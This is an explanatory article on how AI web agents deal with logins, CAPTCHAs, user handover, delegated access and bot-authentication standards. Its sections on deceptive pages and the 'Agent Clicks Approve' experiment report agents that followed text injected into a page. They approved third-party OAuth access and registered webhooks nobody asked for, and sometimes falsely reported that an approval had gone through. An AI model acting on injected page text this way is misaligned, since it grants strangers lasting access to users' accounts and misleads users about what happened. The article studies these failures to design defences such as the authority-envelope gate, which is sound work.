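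Two points in Anthropic's rules are unclear. The ban on "bypassing bot authorizations" presumably covers CAPTCHAs, but it appears only in the description of the older side panel, not in the main list of prohibited actions. Anthropic also says that in every mode Claude needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information, which is hard to reconcile with "Skip all approvals", a mode in which Claude does not pause to ask. A user who chooses that mode cannot easily tell whether the agent will stop at a login form.

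### Asking as one of the model's actions

A model in the agent loop chooses from a fixed list of actions. If the list contains only clicking, typing and scrolling, the model cannot ask for help even when it recognises a login page. Developers have therefore added actions that let the model ask the user for help.

*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 416 desktop tasks, includes an action named CALL_USER among the 17 available to the agent. The agent uses it only to log in to a Google account. It gives up control, a script playing the user enters the credentials, and the agent continues. This tests whether an agent asks at the right moment, but the scripted user is always available and never refuses, so the test reveals little about the rest of a handover.

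*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes two actions that the Chinese phone maker vivo gives its mobile agent for turning to the user. The agent uses "clarify" when the instruction leaves out something it needs, and "call_user" when the next step has a consequence it is not entitled to accept for the user. If a library patron has borrowed two books and asks the agent to renew "my book", the agent should clarify which one. If the library presents new borrowing rules, the agent should stop on that screen, hand over control and give the patron the information needed to decide. The report's examples of such consequences are payments and deletions, but the same reasoning extends to a login. BlueLM-GUI can produce both actions after its first stage of training, and the second stage teaches it when to use them.

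Alibaba's agent uses a single action, "ask_user", to request missing information and to get confirmation before making payments or using sensitive data. In *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), the company's MAI-UI team also describes a separate component that handles user interaction on real phones. It gives the user control for steps that require a person, such as a CAPTCHA, and the task then resumes from the updated screen. A single action is simpler for the model to learn, but a reviewer who sees "ask_user" in a trace has to read the accompanying message to tell whether the agent was requesting information or permission. vivo's list at least separates questions from transfers of control.

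### One question, then an action

An agent that can ask may also keep asking. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, trained an agent under a rule that limits it to one question at each step. The model *M* first takes the user's instruction *i* and a screenshot *s*, and produces a judgement *e* of the scene and a proposed action *a₀*:

(*e*, *a₀*) = *M*(*i*, *s*)

If the model judges the scene normal, *a₀* must be an ordinary action such as a click, and the agent performs it. Four other judgements require a question instead: the instruction lacks information, several choices would satisfy it, the step is sensitive, or something has gone wrong in the environment, such as an unexpected pop-up. Once the user gives an answer *h*, the model runs again on the same screenshot:

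(*e*, *a₁*) = *M*(*i*, *s*, *a₀*, *h*)

This time the model is not allowed to ask, so *a₁* must be an action that uses the answer. For example, if the patron tells the agent to accept the borrowing rules, it clicks "accept".

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark from 622 screenshots of phones, tablets, computers and websites, and counted a step as successful when the agent's action matched the correct one. Each row of the table compares the result of the larger version of their agent with the best result from 13 existing agents.

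| Scene | Best existing agent | VeriOS-Agent, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Several possible choices | 23.8% | 47.6% |
| Missing information | 21.4% | 73.2% |
| Environmental anomaly | 59.1% | 84.1% |
| Sensitive action | 81.5% | 94.1% |
| Normal scene | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| All steps | 54.0% | 73.8% |

The gains came almost entirely from scenes where the agent needed to ask a question, and it remained close to the best on normal ones. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because Wu and colleagues trained their agent on examples from the same benchmark. The results cover single steps in general computer use, so they do not show how often the agent would complete a whole task that included a login.

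In a pilot study, existing agents identified the type of scene correctly only 47% to 61% of the time, compared with 80% for the smaller VeriOS-Agent. When Wu and colleagues added correct question-and-answer pairs to the prompts of four existing models, performance on normal scenes fell for three and stayed the same for the fourth.

The rule works less well for the barriers in the library example. Wu and colleagues consider it an advantage that the user only answers questions and never has to operate the screen, but at a password page the user would have to send the agent the password in a message, which OpenAI tells its users never to do. The second pass also has to produce an action even if the patron replies "what do the new rules say?". A safe agent would need a harmless action for such replies, such as leaving the page unchanged, so that it does not treat an unclear answer as acceptance.

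### Handover in a hosted browser

Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes how developers can hand control to a person using built-in features of Browser Run, its hosted browser service. When the developer's script reaches a page that needs a person, it gets a link to a live view of the browser and sends it to someone, for example by email. It then issues a handover request with written instructions, such as "Please log in", and waits. The person opens the link, works in the same session and clicks "Done" or "Failed". Either click sends the script a completion event indicating whether the handover succeeded, and the script continues or stops.

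The script can set a time limit of up to 30 minutes on the request, after which the completion event reports failure. Without a limit, the request stays open. The link expires separately, after five minutes by default and an hour at most, so developers need to set the two limits together. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the request lasts ten minutes and the link five, so a person who reads the email after seven minutes might find that the link has expired while the script is still waiting.

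A click on "Done" records what the person reported, which may differ from what happened on the page. The patron might click it after entering the password but before the library has accepted the texted code. Cloudflare's simpler method has no "Done" button and avoids this problem by checking the page. Its sample script for the code-sharing site GitHub waits until a hidden field contains a username, then reads it. This confirms that someone has logged in, and a developer could compare the username with the expected one to catch a login to the wrong account. The two methods work well together, since the person can use the button to report giving up and the script can check the page to confirm that the login worked.

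Cloudflare's takeover instructions can also ask the person to approve an action. One example asks them to review a shopping cart and click "Done" to approve the purchase, or "Failed" with a reason if they do not approve. The script receives the same kind of event as it would after a login, so unless the developer keeps the instructions with the event, a later reader will not know whether the person performed a step or approved one.

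### Missed barriers and needless questions

An agent must recognise that it needs a person before it can hand over control. OpenAI's Operator failed to ask for confirmation in about 8% of the test cases that required it, and the agents in Wu and colleagues' pilot study often misjudged the situation. Hidden checks are harder to recognise. If a site shows a false "wrong password" message, like the one in Google Cloud's sample policy, the agent will probably just ask the patron for the password again.

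One remedy is to take some decisions away from the model. Anthropic requires approval for every action on certain websites, and OpenAI advises developers to enforce a list of permitted sites and actions in both their own software and the model's instructions. A harness that stops the agent from typing in password fields does not depend on the model understanding the page, but it would miss a consent screen that looks like any other page with a button.

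Asking too often is also a problem, and training can discourage it, as BlueLM-GUI's reward formula illustrates. Half of the reward for a run depends on the share of necessary sub-goals the agent completed, and half on the number of necessary sub-goals divided by the number of steps taken. An agent that completes all five necessary sub-goals in eight steps scores 0.81. If it adds a question as a ninth step, its score falls to 0.78, which is a reasonable penalty for a needless question. But if the agent needed permission and asked for it, and the model judging the run counts obtaining it as a sixth necessary sub-goal, the score rises to 0.83. The incentive to ask therefore depends heavily on whether the judge counts permission as a sub-goal. The same judge also rates each action separately, which could further reward or punish a question.

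Frequent requests can also teach users to approve without reading. A patron who has allowed a dozen harmless clicks in "Manually approve" mode may allow the next one out of habit, even if it accepts new borrowing rules. Anthropic's automatic mode reduces prompts by having Claude review the actions instead of the patron, but Claude might correctly find the new rules safe when the patron would have refused them. It seems better to save prompts for steps that need the user's own decision and to make each one specific. In its July rules for the cloud browser, OpenAI told users to check the website, the intended recipient, any price or account changes and the proposed action before confirming. A prompt that displayed those details would be harder to approve blindly than a bare request to continue.

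### When nobody answers

Cloud agents can keep working after the user has closed the computer, so nobody may be there when the agent reaches a barrier. The cloud browser pauses until the user returns. This is safe, but the task may still fail, because a texted code usually expires within minutes and the library may end the session while the agent waits. If the patron comes back in the evening, the agent may have to start the login again and request a new code.

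A time limit prevents a forgotten request from staying open indefinitely, provided the script treats silence as a refusal. Cloudflare's completion event reports a timeout as a failure, which makes it easy for the developer to handle silence this way. The earlier version of OpenAI's cloud browser ended the task at a login and returned the page for the user to review, so the patron could still finish the renewal by hand. If nobody responds, an operator should not let the agent look for another way past the barrier.

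In July, OpenAI listed a fault on iPhones in which a task might still appear paused after the user had approved an action. It advised users to reopen the conversation or continue on the web. A user who sees no progress might reasonably approve the action again, so a careful design would tie each approval to one request and ignore duplicates.

### Deceptive pages during a takeover

A takeover protects the password from the model but not from a fraudulent website. If the agent has followed a misleading link, it may ask the user to sign in on an imitation of the real page. The user did not choose the link and may trust the request because it comes from their assistant. The cloud browser cannot use the passwords saved in the user's personal browser. This means the agent cannot access them, but it also removes a warning, since a password manager normally offers a saved password only on the site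 it belongs to.

The phishing review and address preview in OpenAI's sign-in procedure address this risk, but OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards do not eliminate it and has published no error rate for the review. It did test a related defence in Operator, a monitor that paused the agent when it detected a suspected prompt injection, which is text on a page that tries to give the agent instructions. The monitor caught 99% of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. The attempts came from OpenAI's own testing sessions, and the company had updated the monitor in response to attacks found during one of them, so new kinds of attack could well be harder to catch.

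A deceptive page can also mislead the agent about what the user has approved, for instance by stating that the account holder has already accepted the terms. OpenAI tells developers that text on a page cannot grant permission or override the user's instructions. The harness can enforce this by accepting approvals only through its own channel to the user, which websites cannot write to.

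## How permission reaches the website

When the patron approves a renewal, the approval goes to the harness. The library receives only web requests, and what it can learn from them depends on how the agent got into the account.

### Three ways into an account

An agent can use a session the patron has already opened, either in the patron's own browser or in a cloud browser after a takeover. The model receives the account's pages but not the password, and normally not the cookie. To end the agent's access, the patron has to sign out in the browser where the session is running, because signing out on their own laptop may leave a cloud session open.

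A password manager can log the agent in without showing the model the password. The patron saves their library password in an encrypted vault and allows the agent to use that entry. When the agent reaches the login page, the manager's software checks that the page belongs to the library and puts the password straight into the field. The model's next screenshot shows a row of dots. If the model reads a text outline instead of a screenshot, the harness must leave the field's contents out. *Agent Auth & Identity*, a documentation page from Browserbase, which rents cloud browsers to developers, classes the company's connection to the password manager 1Password as delegated access, in which the agent reaches only what the user allows.

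Filling protects the password but does not limit what the agent can do after login. The library receives an ordinary login followed by an ordinary session, in which the agent can do anything the patron can. If the patron later removes the agent's permission to use the vault entry, the agent cannot log in again, but any session already open continues until someone ends it.

A delegated token can give the agent much less access. OAuth, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets an account holder give an outside program limited access without sharing a password. The program, known as the client, sends the patron to the library's own website to log in. A consent screen there names the client and the scope of the access requested, such as viewing and renewing loans. If the patron approves, the library issues a token, which the client sends with each later request. The library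 can make the token expire, for example after an hour. It can also refuse any request outside the token's scope, so the agent could renew the book but not change the postal address. The patron can withdraw the client's access without changing the password or signing out.

| Way in | What the model sees | What the site sees | How to withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited session | The account's pages | The user's session | Sign out wherever the session is running |
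| Password manager | A masked password field, then the account's pages | A normal login, then the user's session | Remove the agent's access to the entry and sign out |
| Delegated token | Only the data within the token's scope | The client, the account and the scope | Revoke the client's access at the site, or let the token expire |

OAuth is the safest of these for the patron, but whether an agent can use it depends on the library. Tokens usually work with a programming interface that a site builds for other software, not with the pages people click through. If a library has no such interface, a web agent needs a session.

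### Why an inherited session is risky

A site cannot tell the user's click from the agent's when both arrive in the same session. This may do little harm when the agent renews a library loan, but it is more serious on an OAuth consent screen, where the site relies on the user to approve an outside program's access to the account. An agent in the user's session can open that screen and press "approve" itself. The program then has its own access, which continues after the agent has finished and the user has signed out.

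*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes an agent in this position as a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by the computer scientist Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A caller who named that file as the destination for the compiler's output could make the compiler overwrite it. The compiler got its authority from one party and the file name from another, and didn't check whether that authority was meant to be used on that file. Similarly, a web agent gets its authority from the user's session and may take the target of its action from the page it is reading.

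Existing web defences do not cover this case. In cross-site request forgery, one website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another. Sites guard against this by checking that the request came from their own form, but an agent passes the check because it opens and submits the genuine form. Browsers also stop a script on one site from reading another site's pages, but an agent can read a page on one site and then act on another.

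### Unauthorised approvals in an experiment

Hossen tested how often this happens by running agents against a purpose-built server in June 2026. The agents combined an open-source browser framework with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. In the consent scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and the attacker wanted the agent to approve an outside program's access to the user's account. In the webhook scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and the attacker wanted it to register a webhook, an address where the service would send the account's future billing events. The attacker could write text on one page that the agent would read, but could not alter the user's task, the browser or the model.

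Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs (53 approvals and 20 webhook registrations). When the same tasks led to a harmless page, the agents made no such request in any of 92 runs, which suggests that the attacker's text was the cause. The consent screen did not stop the agents, although in all 53 approvals it displayed a permission with the word "privileged" in its name, and in ten of them it also included text asking the reader to review the request before approving.

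Hossen then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a written rule that only the user's task, not text on a page, could authorise an approval. Seven of ten consent attacks still succeeded. With the same rule, one of ten succeeded on another version of the test pages, which labelled the parties' roles and used standard OAuth wording. With ten runs in each group, the 95% intervals are wide (35% to 93% and 0.3% to 45%). If the difference is real, a developer who tested such a rule only on clearly labelled pages would think it much safer than it is.

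The 73 out of 73 result comes from two models and one attacker's text per scenario, so it isn't a failure rate for web agents in general. On the labelled pages, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, completed the unauthorised approval in four of ten undefended runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 completed it in all ten. With a different text, GPT-5.4 completed it in none and Claude Haiku 4.5 in four. Some real services also require users to log in again before approving sensitive permissions, but the test server never did.

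### The authority envelope

The defence that worked in Hossen's experiment, called the authority envelope gate, applies the same policy as the written rule, but in the service's own code. The check runs at the point where the service would complete an approval or a registration.

The gate reduces each such action to the details that identify it, called an authority tuple. For an approval, the tuple is

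*t* = (client, account, scope)

and for a webhook it is just the address that will receive the data. The authority envelope *E* is the set of tuples that the user's task authorises. The service receives *E* before the agent loads any page. When a request arrives, the service works out *t* and completes the action only if

*t* ∈ *E*.

For an approval, the service takes the client and account from its own record of the pending request, so the agent cannot misstate them.

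Suppose the patron asks the agent to renew a book and to let an imaginary reading app, ShelfLog, see the loan history on the patron's account. The envelope contains one approval: (ShelfLog, the patron's account, loan history). If a page leads the agent to approve a different app, or to approve ShelfLog for a relative's account, the library rejects the request. If the patron asks only for the renewal, the envelope contains no approvals, and the library rejects any that the agent tries to give. The library rejects these requests even if the agent is completely misled about what the patron wants.

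In some of Hossen's runs, a program produced the envelope by matching fixed patterns to extract details from the user's instruction. In others, a configuration file listed the details. Because neither method used anything from a web page, an attacker's text could change what the agent requested but not what the service would accept.

With the gate in place, the agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected it every time. Some agents retried after a rejection, which brought the total to 103 requests. In all 73 control runs where the user's task named the action, the service allowed it.

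Another control tested whether the gate could detect small differences. The user authorised the right program for an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong approval in all five runs, and the gate rejected each one. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs. If the envelope had named only the program, the gate would have accepted Claude's requests.

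The perfect scores partly reflect the design of the test. The attack tasks authorised nothing, and the gate guarded the only route to the action, so an attack could succeed only if the gate malfunctioned. The authorised tasks used wording that the extraction program already recognised. Ordinary instructions vary far more, and a program that misread one could block an action the user wanted or allow one the user did not want. The gate also compared the scope with the service's own record instead of the user's task. Because a client chooses what scope to request, Hossen concludes that an envelope in real use must also name the scope.

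Vague instructions are a problem even for a perfect extraction program. If the patron tells the agent to do whatever the library's page asks, the program has nothing to put in the envelope, and the library would reject a legitimate approval until the patron asked for it by name. That seems reasonable when the approval grants lasting access to an account, though it would be irritating for every click.

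The gate did not stop the attacker's text from reaching the user. In 49 of the 53 blocked consent attacks, the agent's final answer listed approving the access as a next step. In two others, the agent wrongly reported that the approval had gone through. A user who followed the advice would press the button themselves, giving the library a genuine click from the account holder. Hossen recommends that the service tell the user its decision directly, so the user does not have to rely on the agent's summary.

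The library could use such a gate only if it could identify sessions driven by an agent and receive the envelope through a channel that web pages cannot write to. A company that runs agents on its own applications could arrange this now because it controls both the agents and the applications, but the operator of a public website usually controls only the website.

### Web Bot Auth step by step

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signed requests that would help sites recognise agents. Sites now rely on an agent's network address or the name its software sends with each request, but anyone can copy the name, and many customers of a cloud company may share the same range of addresses. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, sets out the current draft of the standard, which replaces these identifiers with a cryptographic signature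 in five steps.

1. The operator creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one in a file at a standard location on its own website.
2. Before sending a request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign selected parts of it. These must include the address of the destination site and the place where the operator publishes its keys.
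3. The software adds three headers, which are labelled lines sent along with a web request. Signature-Agent gives the location of the keys. Signature-Input lists the signed parts, the key used, and the times when the signature was created and will expire. Signature contains the signature itself.
4. The site fetches the operator's public keys, selects the one named in Signature-Input, and checks the signature against the request it received. It can keep a copy of the keys to save time on later requests.
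5. The site decides what to do with the request.

The table below applies this to the agent's request for the patron's loans page, using the times and key identifier from the draft's sample.

| Part of the request | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Method and path | GET, with the path of the loans page | The agent wants to read this page |
| Host | The library's host name | The request is for the library |
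| Signature-Agent | The operator's web address | The library can find the public keys here |
| Signed parts | The host name and the Signature-Agent value | Changing either one makes the signature invalid |
| Created | 1700000000 | Seconds since the start of 1970, giving a date in November 2023 |
| Expires | 1700011111 | The signature lasts 11,111 seconds, or just over three hours |
| Key identifier | ba3e64== | The library should use the key with this fingerprint |
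| Tag | web-bot-auth | The signature is for this protocol |
| Signature | A string of characters | The result of signing the parts listed above |

The first time the library receives a request from this operator, it fetches the key file and looks for the matching fingerprint. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature and the expiry time. The request is "verified" if every check passes and "invalid" if any fails. If the library cannot reach the key file, the request is "unverified". Meunier and Major keep this result separate because an operator's server failure is not evidence against its agent.

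The sample signature does not cover the path or the method, so it would remain valid on a different request to the library until it expired. The draft therefore recommends signing those parts too, and creating a new signature for each request. A renewal usually sends data in the body of the request, such as the loan's number. The signature protects that data only if the agent adds a digest, a short code calculated from the body, and signs it as well.

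The library can still refuse a verified request or limit signed agents to certain parts of its site. AWS offers Web Bot Auth in its cloud browser for agents, but the feature is off by default and works only on sites protected by Cloudflare, HUMAN Security, Akamai or DataDome.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a particular web address signed those parts of the request. If the address belongs to a known operator, the library can reasonably infer that the operator's systems sent the request. An unfamiliar address is much less informative, because anyone can set one up. An operator with a bad reputation could abandon its address and switch to a new one. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

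Even a familiar address may not identify the company behind the agent. AWS signs requests from its browser service, which other developers use to run their agents. The library could tell from the signature that a request came from AWS's service, but not which developer built the agent or which user it was working for. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a companion file that describes an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. The file could help a site set its policy, although the operator writes the description itself.

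The signature does not prove that the patron approved the renewal, or even that there is a patron. Meunier and Major leave user authentication, authorisation and delegation outside the protocol. They also advise against tying keys to individual people, because sites could use the keys to track those people. If the agents in Hossen's experiment had signed their requests, the signatures on the unauthorised approvals would still have been valid.

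Adding a second signature doesn't solve this. In one of the draft's examples, a user called Alice has an agent that works through a remote browser, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The library could then confirm that the browser had forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it, let alone that Alice had approved the step.

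Hossen cites several proposals for sending an agent's permissions along with its requests, including one for an "Agent Authorization Envelope". Such envelopes could be used with signed requests, so that the signature shows that software is driving the session and the envelope shows which approvals the user's task allows. The library would still have to compare the action with those permissions.

If someone steals an operator's signing key, the operator can remove it from its published file, but a site that has saved a copy of the file may accept the key until it next refreshes that copy. In the draft's sample, that could take a day. A patron who wants to stop one agent cannot do so through this system and has to end the session or revoke the token.

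### Limiting visitors without identifying them

Web Bot Auth requires an operator to identify itself publicly, which may suit a company but not someone who browses through a VPN for privacy. On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced a different approach, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. PACT would let visitors show that they are in good standing without revealing who they are.

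Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) argues that bots do harm mainly by operating on a scale that people cannot match. If a site could limit how much each visitor does, it would not need their name or proof that they were using approved software. But the limit would fail if an attacker could easily pose as thousands of new visitors. PACT therefore ties each visitor to something scarce, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an established account.

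Suppose the patron subscribes to a VPN. The VPN company, which Mozilla calls an Anchor in this role, places a few tokens called Endorsements in the patron's browser. When the patron visits the library's catalogue, the browser exchanges one Endorsement for a Credential. The library, or a company it chooses, handles this exchange as the Moderator. The Moderator has a list of Anchors it trusts, and can verify cryptographically that the Endorsement came from one of them, but not which one.

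The Credential can hold a hidden counter. The library might start it at 20, subtract one for each page and require a balance of at least one. When the browser presents the Credential, the library learns only whether the balance is high enough, and it can't use the Credential to connect one visit with the next. The library can add to the balance of a visitor who behaves well, reduce it after suspicious activity, or end access by refusing to return an updated Credential. The Moderator can reject a used Endorsement, which stops a visitor from exchanging it again to reset the counter.

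An agent could carry its user's Credential, so that its misbehaviour would reduce the user's own access. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) describe this design in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, a draft for the IETF, and point out that a site could not tell from the Credential alone whether the user or the agent had presented it. Alternatively, an operator could act as an Anchor for its own agents, and each Moderator could decide whether to trust that Anchor.

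PACT could help the library with overload, since an agent renewing one book would stay within the limit while a program requesting thousands of pages would exceed it. It would not help if the library wanted a person to press the "renew" button. It also would not make an inherited session safer, because an agent misled by a web page would present the same Credential as the patron.

### Proof that a person stands behind an agent

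Cloudflare said the sites that would issue PACT tokens have "strong knowledge of personhood". According to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026), a token could show either that a person is involved or that an agent is acting for one, but it is unclear what "knowledge of personhood" would mean in practice. Mozilla's technical description sets a lower requirement. A subscription shows that someone has paid, and an account in good standing shows that someone has maintained it. Both make mass abuse harder, but neither proves that the account holder is a person, since a company can also buy a subscription.

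According to Browserbase, an agent using AgentKit, from the company Tools for Humanity, signs a cryptographic proof linked to a verified human identity on the World Chain blockchain. The proof does not reveal who the person is. The user registers a digital wallet once and can reuse it in later sessions. Browserbase accepts this proof from agents that pay for browser sessions themselves, and gives them a browser that its bot-protection partners recognise as legitimate. Agents without the proof still get a working browser.

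Such a credential links an agent to a person but does not show whether that person approved what the agent does. The patron could register in January and be asleep when the agent reaches the library's consent screen in June. The proof would still be valid if the agent accepted borrowing rules that the patron had never seen. It also seems that Browserbase, not the library, checks the proof, so the library would be relying on Browserbase's judgement of who deserves a recognised browser.

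### Privacy and gatekeeping objections

The main privacy worry about PACT is that it moves information from one website to another, which privacy-focused browsers have tried for years to prevent. If the library could see which Anchor had vouched for a patron, it would learn something about where else the patron had an account. The full set of Anchors could even identify the patron. Mozilla replies that the system hides the Anchor and gives the site little more than a yes or no. It argues that this is better than the alternatives sites are turning to, such as demanding an email address or making visitors switch off their VPN.

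The reply is persuasive if the system works as planned, but the protection depends on how people use it. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that visitors cannot hide which Anchor they used from a Moderator that trusts only one. Privacy also depends on enough other visitors holding Credentials under the same policy, and attackers might learn more from the timing of requests. Mozilla says the whole system still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

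Hiding the Anchor also limits the library, because the Moderator has to give every new Credential the same starting balance. A higher balance for visitors from a trusted Anchor would reveal which Anchor they had used. In practice, the library can at first trust everyone only as much as it trusts visitors from the weakest Anchor. A patron with an excellent record elsewhere would have to earn more access at the library by behaving well there.

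Critics also object that PACT could give a few companies control over who may use the web. *PACT the open web doesnt need another trust oligopoly* (2026) argues that it would harm legitimate visitors who have no relationship with a token issuer. Its examples include users of Tor, an anonymity network, as well as web archives, security researchers, feed readers and alternative browsers. Mozilla answers that any website with a suitable source of scarcity could be an Anchor, and that each site would choose its own Moderator. Someone without an Endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as they do today.

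That fallback may get worse. If most visitors carried Credentials, a site would have less reason to maintain a convenient route for everyone else. Mozilla warns that sites with too little information about Anchors would probably choose conservatively, which could create new gatekeepers. It proposes collecting encrypted reports of abuse and combining them into a score for each Anchor, so that sites could judge a new Anchor without identifying its users. It is uncertain whether sites would trust a small Anchor based on such a score.

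The same critical article predicts "token farming", in which abusers stockpile Endorsements, and argues that the likely response would be hardware attestation, where a device certifies the software running on it. Mozilla opposes this too. Google's Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have attested to a visitor's browser, operating system and device, letting sites block any browser they had not approved. Apple has used attestation in its Private Access Tokens since 2022. Mozilla credits Apple's system with protecting privacy, but objects that wider use would make web access depend on expensive hardware from a few manufacturers.

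PACT's designers expect some bad visitors to obtain Endorsements, and they rely on Moderators to reduce those visitors' access or to stop trusting a careless Anchor. This should limit what an abuser can gain from each farmed token, but it may not be enough if abusers can replace the tokens cheaply. Sites would be most tempted to demand proof from hardware in that case.

Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare’s PACT Is Not Live Yet* objects that PACT deals with agents that have a person behind them, while more and more traffic comes from agents that act alone. But the draft by Schlesinger and colleagues says that the same design could serve independent crawlers. The crawlers' operators would need an Anchor that sites were willing to trust, so the dispute about gatekeepers applies here too.

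### Where the standards stand

OAuth is the only finished standard among these protocols. The others are Internet-Drafts, which the IETF treats as work in progress. Each draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it, so the expiry date doesn't indicate when the standard will be ready.

Web Bot Auth is further along than PACT. An IETF working group has adopted it, and the September 2026 draft is on the standards track. That draft developed from *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026), which its two authors submitted as individuals.

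PACT began in the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for browsers. In December 2025, Trouton (2025) of Google suggested that the W3C's anti-fraud community group discuss it. Schlesinger (2026) then invited the group to a workshop at Cloudflare's London office in May, the month before the public announcement. The IETF has created a mailing list for MoLE, but it does not belong to a working group. PACT was not yet in operation at the end of July 2026. Its hidden counter could build on a separate proposal, Schlesinger and Meunier's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2026).

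| Proposal | What it would tell the site | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Which client has access to which account, and with what scope | IETF standard published in October 2012, with security guidance from January 2025 |
| Web Bot Auth | Which published key signed the request | Working-group draft from September 2026, expires 5 March 2027; AWS offers a preview |
| Signature Agent Card | How an operator describes its agent | Draft from June 2026 |
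| PACT, through the MoLE draft | Whether a visitor is within the site's limit | Individual draft from 6 July 2026, expires 7 January 2027 |
| Anonymous Credit Tokens | Whether a hidden balance is high enough | Individual draft from February 2026, with an expiry date of 17 August 2026 |
| AgentKit | Whether a registered person stands behind the agent | Commercial product that Browserbase supports |
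| Authority envelope gate | Whether the user's task authorises this approval | Research prototype |

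## How training demonstrations are collected around these barriers

A developer teaching an agent to renew library books may need thousands of traces. The process that produces them, called a demonstration pipeline, encounters login pages and CAPTCHAs far more often than a patron who renews a book once a month, and usually with no account holder there to help.

### Why pipelines meet more barriers than users

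A pipeline often starts each run in a fresh browser so that one run cannot affect the next. A fresh browser has no session cookie, so the library's site requires the card number and password every time. It also has no history on the site, which can make a hidden check more likely to classify the visitor as a machine.

Many runs may share a network address as well. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) tested agents on live websites in *Back to Basics* and found that bot checks became more frequent as requests from one address increased. On one benchmark they therefore ran only one task at a time on each site and waited two minutes before starting the next. A hundred logins in an hour from one data centre would look to the library much like credential stuffing.

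While demonstrations are being collected, nobody is there to pass on a texted code or decide about new borrowing rules. Developers can create test accounts, but an agent logged in to a real account can make mistakes with real consequences. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fara-1.5*, a report on a family of web agents from Microsoft, that logging in is dangerous for agents without oversight, especially under-trained ones. An agent that is still learning to renew a library book might change the account's postal address instead.

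### What failed runs cost

*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's previous agent, which learned from 145,000 traces produced by other AI models. Those models attempted tasks, mostly on live websites, and a separate set of models checked whether each attempt had succeeded. The developers selected tasks that needed no login, so login pages should explain few of the failures. For two kinds of task, the paper reports results with and without Browserbase's cloud browsers. The last column below is 1 divided by the share of attempts that passed the check.

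| Task | Browser | Ran to an end | Verified as successful | Attempts per verified trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping for one item | Without Browserbase | 25% | 9% | 11.1 |
| Shopping for one item | With Browserbase | 44% | 35% | 2.9 |
| Flights | Without Browserbase | 16% | 3% | 33.3 |
| Flights | With Browserbase | 22% | 11% | 9.1 |

At these rates, 1,000 verified shopping traces would take about 11,100 attempts without Browserbase and 2,900 with it. The figures for flights are less precise because the 3% rate is rounded, so each trace could take anywhere from 29 to 40 attempts. Further filtering removed some verified traces before training, so each usable trace took more attempts than these figures suggest. Each failed attempt also sends more automated traffic to a website, which may trigger more checks.

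Blocking could plausibly explain the difference, because Browserbase has arrangements with bot-protection companies. But the two sets of runs may also have differed in their websites, tasks, dates or network locations. Among shopping runs that finished, the verifiers accepted 36% without Browserbase and 80% with it. If blocking had only cut runs short, these shares should have been similar. Some blocked agents may have given up and reported the problem, which would count as finishing but not as succeeding. Easier tasks in the Browserbase set could produce the same pattern, although successful runs were about equally long in both sets (10.2 and 11.3 actions). A better-recognised browser solved only part of the problem, since 55% of shopping runs with Browserbase still stopped with an error.

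### Leaving sites out

The simplest response is to drop any site that blocks the pipeline. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) did this in *WEB-SHEPHERD* when they collected demonstrations to train a model that judges agents' steps. They started with websites from Mind2Web, an older dataset, and removed those that demanded a CAPTCHA or rejected their browser, which left 50. People performed the demonstrations through a tool that controlled the browser with automation software, so the excluded sites were turning away people because of the software they used.

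Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, built a benchmark of tasks that span several websites. They began with 139 popular candidate sites and dropped the 31 that blocked automation or required a login, leaving 108, so that a lack of access would not be mistaken for a lack of ability. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to test whether agents can drag maps and read charts. The tasks were hard enough without barriers, as the best of eight agents completed 8.0% of them.

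Excluding sites from training respects their refusal, but it gives the agent no practice with the pages it will later meet in a user's account. The Fara-1.5 report criticises Microsoft's own earlier pipeline for this, since the agent never saw a successful login, a confirmed purchase or a sent message. An agent trained only on open sites may not know how to use the library's login page, and it has had no practice in stopping there to ask the patron.

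A list of open sites can also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues excluded CAPTCHA-protected websites from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites (*An Illusion of Progress?*, 2025). When Pham-Dinh and colleagues used it the following year, nine of its sites regularly blocked their agents. Those sites may have added checks, or they may have blocked the particular network the agents were using.

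### How exclusions change a score

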